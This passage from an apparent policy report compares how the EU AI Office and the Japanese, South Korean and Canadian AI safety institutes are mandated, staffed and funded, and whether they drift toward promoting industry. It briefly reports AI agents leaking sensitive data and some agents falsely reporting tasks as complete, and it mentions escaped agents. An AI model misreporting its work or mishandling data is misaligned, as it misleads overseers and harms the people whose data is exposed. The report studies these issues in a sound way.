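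The omnibus calls on the Commission to provide enough people, money and technical resources, including permanent expert staff, but it gives no figure in that passage, and the resources are subject to the EU's normal budget process. The Office also has more work. It has to supervise more systems, answer national authorities within four months and help companies with guidance and templates. When the high-risk duties begin to apply, the Commission will also be responsible for pre-sale checks on some of the systems the Office supervises. These tasks could take up all of the 40 or so extra posts expected during 2027, leaving no additional staff to test frontier models.

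A staff shortage alone does not show drift, though; we could say that growth was crowding out safety only if the safety unit's share fell or its engineers moved to other work. Virkkunen's totals are for one moment in 2026 and do not show how many posts are empty, how many specialists have left, or whether the share has changed.

The political signals are also mixed. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported on 16 September that von der Leyen had called for slower development of the most powerful models. Eleven days later the New York Times reported that she and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, because doing so could harm Europe's economy and geopolitical position if other countries did not follow. The commissioners also decide on the Office's staff and on large fines, so they could endorse its safety work in speeches and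 still leave it too weak to finish a difficult case.

### The seven indicators

| Indicator | 2024 | Late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Office | Same | None |
| Legal mandate | Enforce the coming AI Act; promote AI | Binding powers over models since August; more systems to supervise | Stronger on safety |
| Stated mission | Enforcement and growth together | Both, with more prominence for innovation since 2025 | Slightly towards industry |
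| Range of risks | Systemic and unforeseen risks | Loss of control named in the Code and in formal requests | Wider |
| Staff and money | 140 planned, about 80 still to recruit | More than 140, over 40 on safety; many new tasks | More staff, but probably more work per person |
| Published work | Mainly preparation for the Act | Rules, guidance and summaries of meetings | Little evidence either way |
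| Consequences | No enforcement powers yet | Formal requests to over 30 developers, then to OpenAI and Anthropic | Stronger, with results still unknown |

The AI Office has not moved towards industry as the American center has. The legal evidence for this is very strong, since the Office's powers have grown and only Parliament and the member states together could remove them. There is also good evidence that the Office takes loss of control seriously, but nearly all of it dates from after the summer's incidents. Enforcement is the least certain, because four months of questions cannot show whether the Commission would restrict a popular American model or fine its maker. The Commission could avoid that decision for years without changing the Office's mandate.

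## Japan's safety institute under a law that promotes AI

The EU gave its AI Office powers through a law about risk. Japan's 2025 AI law aims instead to get more AI developed and used, and it gives the country's AI Safety Institute no powers. The cabinet has still used plans made under the law to order the institute to double its staff and test the most capable models. The law's focus on promotion may have pulled the institute away from safety work or helped fund more of it.

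### An institute run by committee

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for an institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and the government opened it in February 2024. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April draft plan for strengthening the institute, lists its founding tasks as studying safety evaluation and the standards for it, working out how to carry out evaluations, and cooperating with similar bodies abroad. Its three roles today are similar. It helps the government with research and standards, collects information from industry and universities, and works towards an international consensus.

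The Cabinet Office leads the council of ministries that sets policy for Japan's AI Safety Institute. The council's members range from the defence ministry and the police to the ministries of health and agriculture. But the Cabinet Office does not supervise the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which houses the institute's secretariat and answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. In December 2025 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked for the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of the IPA, which would require a change in the law. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo, according to slides that the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) published in July.

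The Japan AI Safety Institute's broad definition of AI safety does not directly mention loss of control or dangerous capabilities. It uses "security" to mean protecting AI systems from weaknesses and outside attacks, so it covers a model that can break into other people's computers only through its general wording about risks to society.

### A law without fines

The AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. Article 1 of the English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), gives the law's purpose as improving citizens' lives and developing the economy. Under Article 3, Japan should keep the ability to develop AI itself and make its AI industry more competitive internationally. Because people can misuse AI to commit crimes, leak personal data or infringe copyright, the article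 also requires measures against such misuse, including transparency.

Under the Act, companies that use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures. Article 16 has the government collect information about AI, analyse cases in which improper use has violated people's rights, and consider how to respond. The government can then give companies guidance and advice or take "other necessary measures". That phrase is broad, but the article does not explicitly give officials the power to demand access to a model. The Act has no chapter on penalties, so a company that ignored the advice would face no fine under it, although it could still break other laws, such as those on personal data.

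The institute's role is to give technical support to these investigations. The Cabinet Office lists deepfakes, infringement of intellectual property, and discrimination in education and hiring among their subjects. Britain, by contrast, removed bias from its institute's work in 2025.

Article 18 requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. A headquarters made up of the prime minister and all the other ministers drafts the plan, and the cabinet approves it. The Act does not fix the institute's tasks, so the cabinet can set new ones in each plan without asking parliament.

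In its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute says Japan promotes AI safety mainly through "soft law", or voluntary guidelines for companies, while the government considers whether it needs more regulation. *Post Election Japan*, a law firm's note (JD Supra), describes the institute as supporting an "adoption-first approach" by building trust in AI.

### "The most AI-friendly country in the world"

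The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. Its opening chapter is subtitled "Aiming to Become 'the most AI-friendly country in the world'". The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune translates the phrase as "easiest place in the world to develop and deploy AI", which is closer to the Japanese and makes the commercial meaning clearer.

The government chose this goal because it believes Japan has fallen behind. The first figures in *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), a talk about what the Cabinet Office expects from the institute, show that about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI in 2024, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) treats reducing risks partly as a way to close this gap. The government wants to "dispel public anxiety" so that more people will try AI.

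The second plan, which the cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, keeps the phrase in the text but drops it from the chapter heading. The title now includes the term "AI Transformation", and the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) adds the slogan "A Stronger Nation. Greater Prosperity."

Between the two plans, the phrase also entered the institute's own mission. In January 2026 its role was still to support efforts by government and industry to promote the safe use of AI, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026). In the April draft, the Cabinet Office gave it a new purpose: to have the knowledge and technology needed for trustworthy AI, and to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. The draft set out three missions:

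- spreading good AI products and services that people can trust
- speeding up innovation and making Japan's AI industry more competitive, partly through international standards
- deterring events that threaten national security, including harm to people's lives and property

The first two missions are mainly about promotion and the third is about security. In May, Murakami presented the new purpose as the institute's own but described the three missions as still under consideration (村上, 2026, in *JAI-Trust*). The English slides from July still have the older wording about safe use. The institute may not have updated them, or the government may not have settled the change, so the new mission is weaker evidence of drift than it first appears.

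Japanese officials had studied the British and American renamings before they wrote the draft, and the new missions include the aims they saw in both. They could plausibly have copied those aims, but the draft bases the missions on the cabinet's plan, which is enough to explain most of them.

### Two plans in seven months

In the first plan, the cabinet ordered the institute to expand "immediately" to about twice its size, with Britain's 200 staff as the benchmark. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the institute had roughly 30 staff before the expansion. It also reported that members of an expert panel had asked for numerical targets for AI use and investment as well, but the government rejected these as premature.

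Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers on 19 December to aim for 200 people at the institute. The ruling party wanted developers around the world to ask the institute to evaluate their frontier models before release. It wanted Japan to build the same ability as the British institute, which already does this kind of work.

The first plan covered a wide range of risks, from false outputs and discrimination to cyberattacks. The institute was to evaluate models for safety, "broader appropriateness" and security. The second plan, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), is more specific about the most capable models. The institute is to evaluate them proactively "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security". It must also collect information on and evaluate models' cybersecurity performance, including how well they can hack.

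The government drafted the second plan with the hacking abilities of new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. But the wording about deterring threats to national security was already in the April draft, and Takaichi had asked for "AI security" in December, so the new models seem to have strengthened a change already under way.

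The cabinet added this security work to the institute's existing tasks, which include writing guidelines for safe AI development and use. The second plan also mentions guardrails (limits built into AI systems) and ways to trace what a system has done. Ministries are to use the institute's evaluation results when they revise their rules. The government promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act, so the law, which is mild now, may become stricter.

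Loss of control is still missing from the institute's plans. The second plan warns of large failures caused by chains of malfunctions, a risk close to loss of control, and of AI agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own. The April roadmap schedules tests on chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement by the end of fiscal 2028, but none on whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown. The government has since signed the Paris Declaration, which covers loss of control, so it has acknowledged a wider range of risks than it has publicly asked its institute to test.

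### Teams, staff and money

In March 2026 the secretariat had six teams: strategy and planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards, and utilisation. The utilisation team ran a working group with industry and studied how companies use AI. By July its organisation chart showed three teams: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Standards and business use no longer had separate teams, and evaluation appeared in a team's name for the first time.

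The government probably wasn't trying only to promote AI when it reorganised the institute this way, but the organisation chart doesn't show how many people work in each team or what they do. The working group with industry still existed in July, with subgroups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether products meet standards). Some of the old work has probably moved to the new teams.

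The staffing requests give a better idea of priorities. In April the Cabinet Office was asking ministries to lend the institute 13 officials:

| Planned work | Officials |
|---|---|
| Safety guidelines for sectors such as healthcare and finance, data quality, and certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Administration | 3 |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how people use and misuse AI | 1 |

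More of these officials would work on guidelines and certification than on security. They would also stay only one or two years, a short time to learn how to evaluate frontier models. The institute was hiring AI engineers and researchers separately, but has said limits on civil servants' pay make recruitment difficult.

There is no public evidence that the staff has doubled. The staff numbered 31 in the April draft, including some who also worked for other organisations. In May Murakami still described growth to 60 as a plan. The South Korean lawmaker's figure from September is also 31, though it may repeat the April count. Adding all 13 borrowed officials would bring the total to 44 if nobody left. The cabinet said the expansion should happen "immediately", but the roadmap's deadlines are March 2027 for 60 staff and March 2029 for 100.

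The institute received ¥380 million in the extra budget for fiscal 2024. In the extra budget for fiscal 2025, the government set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it, about 23 times as much. Part of the 2025 money pays for evaluation tools and preparatory work on a testbed for frontier models and agents, and part goes to another research institute for work on robots that cooperate with people. The ¥8.8 billion equals about 2% of the more than ¥400 billion that Takaichi said the government's latest economic package contained for AI. It is a one-off payment, and in April officials were still considering how to give the institute stable funding.

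### Guides for companies

The institute's main publications since March 2025 are mostly advice for organisations that build or use AI. The table sorts them by main purpose, although several serve more than one.

| Publication | Date | Main framing |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to evaluation perspectives, revised | March 2025 | Safety |
| Guide to red-teaming methods, revised | March 2025 | Safety and security |
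| Known attacks on AI systems | March 2025 | Security |
| Open-source evaluation tool | September 2025 | Safety |
| Report on how AI affects society | October 2025 | Safety |
| Data quality guidebook | December 2025 | Competitiveness |
| Approach to AI incidents | January 2026 | Safety and security |
| Guides for chief AI officers | March 2026 | Competitiveness and safety |

This work is most often framed as safety work, and much of it is practical. The revised red-teaming guide includes detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype system. The evaluation tool provides test questions and data based on the institute's general advice, so companies no longer have to write their own. About ten companies then joined a task force to discuss improvements.

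The guides for chief AI officers, the executives in charge of a company's AI, are closer to business consulting. They aim to help companies balance "maximizing ROI" (return on investment) with reducing risks and following the law. They also cover audits and who is responsible for what, which could prevent harm. But any management consultancy could have written much of this, while few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

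The Cabinet Office was surprisingly critical of this output. It said the institute lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, so it only produced safety guides for companies. The institute had released a tool built by outside companies such as NEC, and had given other countries data produced by Japan's National Institute of Informatics. It had not checked models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions. The Cabinet Office was asking for more staff, which gave it a reason to make the problem look serious, but its criticism fits the institute's publication list.

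Its remedy is for industry and government to develop benchmarks together, which the institute would use in its own evaluations. Companies know how hospitals or factories use AI, so they can suggest realistic tests, but they may also prefer tests that their products will pass. The institute can limit this problem by having its own staff write some of the tests and keep them secret until the evaluation is over.

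Access to foreign models is another weakness. The agreement with Anthropic covers sharing information, developing evaluation tools and discussing trends, but the Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to unreleased models. On the day the two sides signed the agreement, Takaichi thanked Anthropic's chief executive for cooperating on safety and asked for more investment in Japan. The institute may find it harder to publish bad results about a company that the prime minister is trying to attract.

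The Japanese institute's latest known activity, the October workshop with its South Korean counterpart, was more technical. According to 春夏冬, the workshop had 30 participants, and the Korean side presented its work on model evaluation and on red-teaming models that handle images as well as text.

### Captured, funded or broad from the start

| Indicator | At or near the founding | Late 2026 | Direction |
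|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Same | None |
| Legal mandate | Government decision; no powers | Same, with new tasks from cabinet plans | More tasks, no more power |
| Stated mission | Study evaluation and standards; cooperate abroad | Draft missions on trusted products, competitiveness and national security | Towards industry and security |
| Range of risks | Fairness, privacy, security and transparency | Hacking ability added; weapons planned; no loss of control | Wider |
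| Staff and money | About 30 staff by 2025; ¥380 million extra for fiscal 2024 | 31 at last count; ¥8.8 billion extra for fiscal 2025 | More money, no proven growth in staff |
| Published work | Guides for companies | Guides, an evaluation tool and management advice | Slightly towards industry |
| Consequences | No clear record | Ministries told to use its results | Too early to judge |

The Cabinet Office complained that the institute did too little testing, and the cabinet ordered it to evaluate frontier models. These actions suggest that the government wanted more than a harmless body that reassured customers, since it could have left the institute as it was. The argument that the institute now mostly serves to promote AI rests mainly on its draft missions and its recent business guides.

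The government's goal of promoting AI has helped to pay for the institute. The order to double its staff came in a plan made under the promotion law, and ministers could justify the spending because they thought public anxiety was slowing adoption. They could withdraw this support if they decided that people would use AI anyway. The focus on adoption also gives the institute a reason to concentrate on risks that worry customers. Loss of control gets less attention because it has little to do with whether a small company buys an AI product.

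The best explanation is that the institute had a broad industrial mission from the start. The government's innovation strategy for 2024 made it the central AI safety institution, under a heading that combined competitiveness with safety and security. One of its first projects, begun in February 2024, compared terms in Japan's AI guidelines for business with those in an American risk framework. By December 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), a recruitment guide, presented safety as the basis for competitive technology and innovation. The April draft made this aim more explicit.

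On present evidence, the Japanese institute has not drifted from its founding task of working out how to evaluate AI. Its stated mission has moved closer to the American center's, but its orders to test models have moved it closer to that founding task and to the British institute. The evidence for this is good for plans and funding but weak for actual testing, because the institute has not yet shown that it can evaluate a frontier model by itself.

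The institute's independence will be hardest to maintain when a finding hinders AI adoption. About 180,000 government employees use GENAI, the state's own generative AI service, and ministers present it as an example for the rest of the country. If the institute found a serious fault in a model used in GENAI, the second plan would require ministries to take account of the result, but the same passage does not require anyone to publish it.

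## South Korea's statutory institute and its small budget

South Korea's parliament wrote the country's AI Safety Institute into a statute, which gives it a firmer mandate than the other technical bodies compared here. Japan's cabinet, for example, can give its institute new tasks with every plan it adopts. The South Korean institute also has one of the smallest budgets, and in 2026 two members of the governing party publicly criticised how little the government was spending on AI safety.

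### A partner for companies

The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, less than a week after the Network's launch. Its host is the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research body under the science ministry. Asia Business Daily's report on the opening lists three groups of risks:

- technical limits, such as malfunctions, hallucinations and bias
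- human misuse, such as harmful information, hacking and deepfakes
- loss of control, including AI that copies itself, AI weapons and superintelligence

This broad list includes bias, which Britain removed from its institute's work a few months later, and loss of control, which Japan's definition of AI safety leaves out.

The director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". Kim also promised to make sure that Korean AI companies met no obstacles when expanding abroad. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and other organisations formed a consortium around the institute to share solutions, so that safety rules would not hold companies back. The institute has served industry from its first day, so the help it gives companies in 2026 is weak evidence that its mandate has drifted.

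Deepfakes were an early priority, and the government had already set aside money to counter them in 2025. Earlier in 2024, Korean users of the messaging app Telegram had used AI to make sexual images, mostly of underage girls (Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*).

The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI. It planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. Asia Business Daily thought this was too few, noting that Britain's institute had about 130 staff and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year, well over 100,000 US dollars.

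### One law for promotion and trust

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, about a month after the institute opened, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 1 combines protecting human rights and dignity with "strengthening national competitiveness", according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

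Article 12 of the Act covers the institute. As Lee explains, it has the science minister establish, designate or operate a body to research and analyse AI safety risks and to cooperate with others on them. The minister could not remove safety from that task unless parliament amended the Act. But the Act gives less protection to the institute's funding, which parliament sets separately in the yearly budget.

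The list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows how the Act divides its attention.

| Part of the Act | Number of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and institutions | 7 | National AI plans, the president's AI council, the AI Safety Institute |
| Technology and industry | 17 | Help for small firms and startups, AI clusters, data centres |
| Ethics and trust | 10 | Transparency, safety of very large systems, duties for high-impact AI |

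According to Lee, lawmakers boast that 80–90% of the Act is about promoting industry. Counted by article, the share is lower, with promotion accounting for 17 of the 27 articles (63%) in the two main chapters. The institute's article is outside both chapters, with the provisions on plans and institutions, and is separate from those on companies' duties and the penalties for breaking them.

The Act sets duties for two kinds of AI. "High-impact" AI is used in areas such as healthcare, nuclear safety, hiring, lending and schools. Companies that use it must publish how they manage its risks, how they protect users and whom to contact. "High-performance" AI is defined by the amount of computation used to train it, whatever its purpose. The ministry's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Article 32 requires safety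 measures for AI that reaches this threshold. A system that falls into both groups must meet both sets of duties.

The penalties are very light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars). Lee counts only four breaches that can lead to a fine, including a company's failure to register a representative in Korea. The ministry has also said it will not fine anyone until at least January 2027, a year after the Act took effect.

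Companies had asked for more time, and at least one lawmaker had proposed delaying the Act until 2029. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI startups, 98% said they were not ready to comply. Civil-society groups complain instead that the Act does too little for people whom AI harms. If someone uses AI to turn a photograph into a sexual image, the Act requires only a watermark on the result, although a separate law on sexual violence can punish the person who made it.

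Parliament amended the Act before it took effect. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*, reported on 31 December that the changes reorganised the president's AI committee and prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They also increased support for innovation, for AI in the public sector and for vulnerable groups. The amendment did not change the disputed duties and penalties.

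The Korea Legislation Research Institute lists three articles added since the Act was first passed. One provides help with the cost of using AI products, and the other two support research institutions. All three are in the chapter on technology and industry, so the law now puts slightly more emphasis on promoting AI without taking anything away from the AI Safety Institute.

### Forty-two models and one detailed report

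In May 2026 the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list gave little beyond the models' names and test categories, and generally did not include results, according to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. The main exception was Kanana, a model from the internet company Kakao. The institute evaluated Kanana with a Korean standards body, the Telecommunications Technology Association, and presented the work as the country's first AI safety evaluation.

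The institute tested 42 models in 16 months, or more than two a month. It had only six technical evaluators in September 2026, so it could not have spent long attacking each model by hand, and most of the tests were probably automated.

The secrecy made some people question what the institute was achieving. People in the industry suspected that it did not want to reveal how far Korean models lagged behind foreign ones. Some of these models came from a science ministry programme that pays companies to build "independent" foundation models, and the institute ran safety evaluations for that programme. In each round, the ministry drops some companies and gives more computing power to the rest. A bad safety result could therefore embarrass the ministry that oversees the institute's host, which is a conflict of interest even if nobody interferes with the tests.

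In June 2026 Kim promised to publish future evaluations as fully as possible unless the company concerned refused, but said the institute might hide some models' names at a company's request. These exceptions matter because the company with the worst result has the most reason to refuse.

The institute had published its first detailed report a few days earlier, on 15 June. It described a joint test with Singapore's AI Safety Institute of whether AI agents leak sensitive data. The testers gave the agents normal instructions, so the test covered mistakes in everyday work rather than deliberate attacks. It compared how well each agent did its job with how safely it handled data. The Korean institute ran experiments in its own test environment. The report calls the models A, B, C and so on.

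The agents sometimes looked up, passed on or revealed sensitive information when they should not have. Even agents that were good at their tasks did not reliably protect sensitive data, and the report describes many such cases as a mismatch between awareness and action. This is a practical problem for companies, which tend to choose an agent by how well it does the work. An agent that can prepare a customer report without errors might still send it to someone who has no right to see it.

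Some agents also reported that a task was complete when they had not run the tool it required. A tester who read only the final message would have counted such a run as a success, so testers have to check the record of what the agent did.

The Network's last published joint test had also covered leaks by agents, and South Korea and Singapore continued this work on their own. The Network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 and discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents, according to UK AISI.

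By October, the institute was testing new models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous behaviour by agents, according to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026), which reports on a visit there. Autonomous behaviour is the category closest to loss of control, so the institute still works on that risk two years after it opened. It is unclear how much time the staff spend on it.

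### From testing models to helping people

Some of the institute's newer work is closer to consumer protection. Kim told 김 in November that people who never use AI can be harmed by tasks others give an agent. An agent with too much freedom might delete files or spend money, so Kim wants a person to approve any action that is hard to undo. Kim also wants separate AI systems to monitor agents, and records that let investigators find out whether the user's instruction or the agent's judgement caused an accident.

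The institute plans to open a public portal for reports of harm, possibly in early 2027. Staff would give people information or refer them to the responsible authority. On 12 November the institute and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and risks. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned. It has also taken part in evaluations of AI that Kakao and the National Assembly planned to use.

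These tasks add to the founding list of risks without replacing any of it. They could still take staff away from testing if the portal attracts thousands of complaints, because handling them would require staff and the institute has few to spare.

Kim has also asked the government for a shared test facility for Korean companies, cut off from outside networks. An agent that misbehaved during a test there could not reach anyone else's computers, which is a good safety reason for such a facility after the summer's incidents with escaped agents. It would also save companies the cost of building their own.

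Kim accepts that the institute cannot evaluate everything. An expert on dangerous chemicals is unlikely to know how an app might make teenagers dependent on it, so Kim wants private companies to specialise and the institute to help them grow. Kim also wants other countries to recognise Korean safety results, so that companies do not have to repeat similar tests in each market. This is a more practical version of the promise Kim made to exporters at the opening.

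### Agreements with three developers

In 2026 South Korea made agreements with three of the leading AI developers. 이 describes their contents.

| Developer | Date | Korean signatory | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Science ministry | Safety frameworks and test methods |
| OpenAI | 17 June 2026 | AI Safety Institute | Sharing test methods for high-risk fields; joint tests of safety and hallucination |
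| Anthropic | 18 June 2026 | Science ministry | Red-teaming of agents; tests of misuse in Korean; sharing information on cyber threats |

The institute will use its own Korean-language test data in its work with OpenAI. This data is probably the most useful thing it can offer a foreign developer, which has more computing power and engineers but may know much less about how its model behaves in Korean.

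The descriptions do not mention a right to test models before release. In November, after the June agreements and ten months after the Act took effect, Kim still named access to models as a problem. Britain has better access even though South Korea has the stronger statute, so a reputation for skilled testing seems to help more than a legal mandate without powers.

Kim also said in September that South Korea would offer to check American and Chinese AI systems if the two countries needed a third country to do it, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*. Washington had just proposed to Beijing that each side inform the other of serious AI accidents. Such notices would not settle who should check the facts, since neither country is likely to let the other inspect its most important systems. Kim thought international controls similar to those in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation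 Treaty might eventually follow.

Kim called this a hope for now, because South Korea would first need strong frontier AI technology and better evaluation skills. It would also need China's trust, but it is an American ally, and all three of its 2026 agreements are with American companies or their subsidiaries. A joint evaluation by several countries' institutes would be more realistic. In August Kim told the British officials who coordinate the Network that South Korea would gladly take part in one.

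### What the 224-fold gap measures

Lee Ju-hee, a member of the National Assembly for the governing Democratic Party, used ministry data to compare AI spending in the South Korean government's draft budget for 2027. The draft allocates 6.149 trillion won (about 4 billion US dollars) to AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won (about 18 million dollars) to safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1 (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1.

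The comparison is fair as long as readers know what each figure covers.

| Budget item | Amount in won | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministry, 2027 | 29.7 trillion | All of its work; final budget |
| AI, 2027 | 9.4 trillion | The ministry's AI spending; final budget |
| AI performance and infrastructure, 2027 | 6.149 trillion | Models, computing and data; government draft |
| New AI processors, 2027 | 3.85 trillion | The largest part of performance and infrastructure; government draft |
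| AI safety and trust, 2027 | 27.4 billion | Evaluation, red-teaming, deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments; government draft |
| AI Safety Institute, 2026 | 8.9 billion | The institute's budget for one year |

Safety's share is 0.3% of the ministry's AI budget, not of its whole budget as 박 states. The AI budget is about a third of the total. According to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, the ministry accounts for only 57% of the government's AI spending. Other ministries certainly add to the spending on promotion and may add to the spending on safety.

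One purchase accounts for much of the ratio. The government wants 10,000 of Nvidia's next generation of processors to build a Korean model that can compete with the world's best. Without that purchase, the ratio would still be about 84 to 1.

The draft raised spending on safety by about 36% and spending on performance and infrastructure by 116%. At those rates, performance and infrastructure would receive roughly 141 times as much as safety in 2026. The safety figure leaves out some security spending. The draft also funds AI models specialised in cybersecurity and automatic defences against AI hacking, which the ministry seems to count as technology development.

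Lee Ju-hee raised the figures at a parliamentary audit on 6 October and asked whether the government was pressing only the accelerator. The ministry replied that it would announce safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

Parliament passed the budget on 2 December. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that the AI total stayed at 9.4 trillion won and does not list safety among the main items. Parliament raised the ministry's overall budget to 29.729 trillion won, according to *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026). The increase over the draft was about 80 billion won, or about three times the planned spending on safety. Lawmakers could have doubled the safety budget without visibly changing the AI total, so the 27.4 billion won should count as a proposal until the ministry publishes the final figure.

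### Six evaluators and five servers

The institute's budget for 2026 is 8.9 billion won (about 6 million US dollars), a little under half of what the ministry appears to have spent on safety and trust that year, if that total includes the institute.

The British budget is about 121.6 billion won and the American one 23.2 billion, according to figures from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, another Democratic Party lawmaker, which 김 reported in September. Britain's budget is therefore nearly 14 times as large as South Korea's. The American figure is about 15 million dollars, while the Associated Press gives 10 million, but either amount is larger than the Korean institute's budget.

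The institute has five servers with specialised AI processors, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee Jeong-heon's office considers this too little to test models with a trillion parameters, or models that run without safeguards. The government could help without a new budget line by giving the institute just 1% of the 10,000 new processors. Servers of this kind usually hold eight each, so those 100 processors would probably more than double the institute's computing power.

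Having only six evaluators is harder to fix than a shortage of machines, because specialists take longer to find. Lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon blames the institute's position inside ETRI for its hiring trouble and limited independence. Lee wants parliament to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute control over its own budget and staff. That would also make the institute somewhat more independent of the ministry whose models it tests.

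### Underfunding and drift

| Indicator | At the founding | Late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Same | None |
| Legal mandate | Government decision; no powers | Statute; still no powers | More secure |
| Stated mission | Reduce AI risks; help companies abroad | Same, with reports of harm from the public | Slightly wider |
| Range of risks | Technical limits, misuse, loss of control | Hacking, biological risks, data leaks, autonomous agents | Stable |
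| Staff and money | 8 staff, about 30 planned | 6 technical evaluators; ₩8.9 billion | Weak throughout |
| Published work | None yet | A list of 42 models; one detailed report | More open since June |
| Consequences | None yet | Checks before Kakao and the National Assembly use AI | Little public evidence |

The Korean case doesn't quite fit the argument that underfunding an institute gets a government the same result as changing its mandate, with less criticism. The institute was small from the start, so it didn't lose resources it once had, and the ministry's spending on safety has grown. The widening gap shows that the government cares much more about building AI than about testing it, but the institute still works on the safety risks listed at the opening.

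A shortage of money could still cause drift later. Automated tests in Korean are cheap, and companies and ministries ask for them. Tests of whether an agent escapes control need long runs, a secure facility and scarce specialists. If the institute has to choose between the two every year, it may gradually do less of the expensive testing without anyone deciding it should. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because for most of the 42 models they don't know the results or how thorough the tests were.

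If parliament gives the institute the budget it needs, it might also require the institute to cover a narrower range of risks than it started with. Lee Jeong-heon argues for an independent institute as part of a national "AI security" system against threats that have already appeared, a description that fits hacking better than bias or loss of control.

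## Canada's institute and the ministers who steer it

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, unlike its South Korean counterpart, has no statute, so the minister in charge of AI largely decides what it does. In 2026, a mass shooting led the minister to give it a task that looked much like a regulator's.

### An office with two research partners

François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, launched Canada's AI safety institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million (about US$35 million) over five years. Hemmadi reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024) that the institute's mandate included testing models, but officials had not yet decided which risks to look for or whether to seek access to models before their release. Champagne argued that people would adopt AI if they trusted it, and that adoption would raise productivity.

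The institute is an office in the industry department. It coordinates policy and international work, but much of the research happens elsewhere. CIFAR, a research organisation that also runs programmes under the national AI strategy, received C$27 million, more than half of the original funding. It funds projects that researchers propose, and helps Canada's three national AI institutes hire scientists to study safety. The National Research Council, a government research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses.

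This split limits what a minister can change quickly. The government can redirect the council's work by choosing different projects, but it would probably have to renegotiate its agreement with CIFAR to redirect the rest.

*Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a briefing note for the minister from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, describes the early research. It is dated September 2025 but mentions projects from that November, so officials must have updated it later. The council's stream had 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents. CIFAR announced ten grants in June 2025 for work on misinformation, models aligned with human values, and safety in real-world use. In November it added two longer projects, one on AI-generated content in the justice system and one on AI models that treat speakers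 of minority dialects unfairly.

Canada's institute also signed a C$1 million partnership with the British one to fund alignment research and contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the Network's multilingual tests.

The institute has an agreement on safety research and testing with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large AI models. The government wants Cohere to succeed. It has a separate agreement to use the company's products, and a Conservative member of parliament said in February 2026 that the government had given Cohere C$240 million for a data centre. That is almost five times the institute's original budget. The institute therefore has much the same conflict of interest as South Korea's institute.

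### A minister with a general letter

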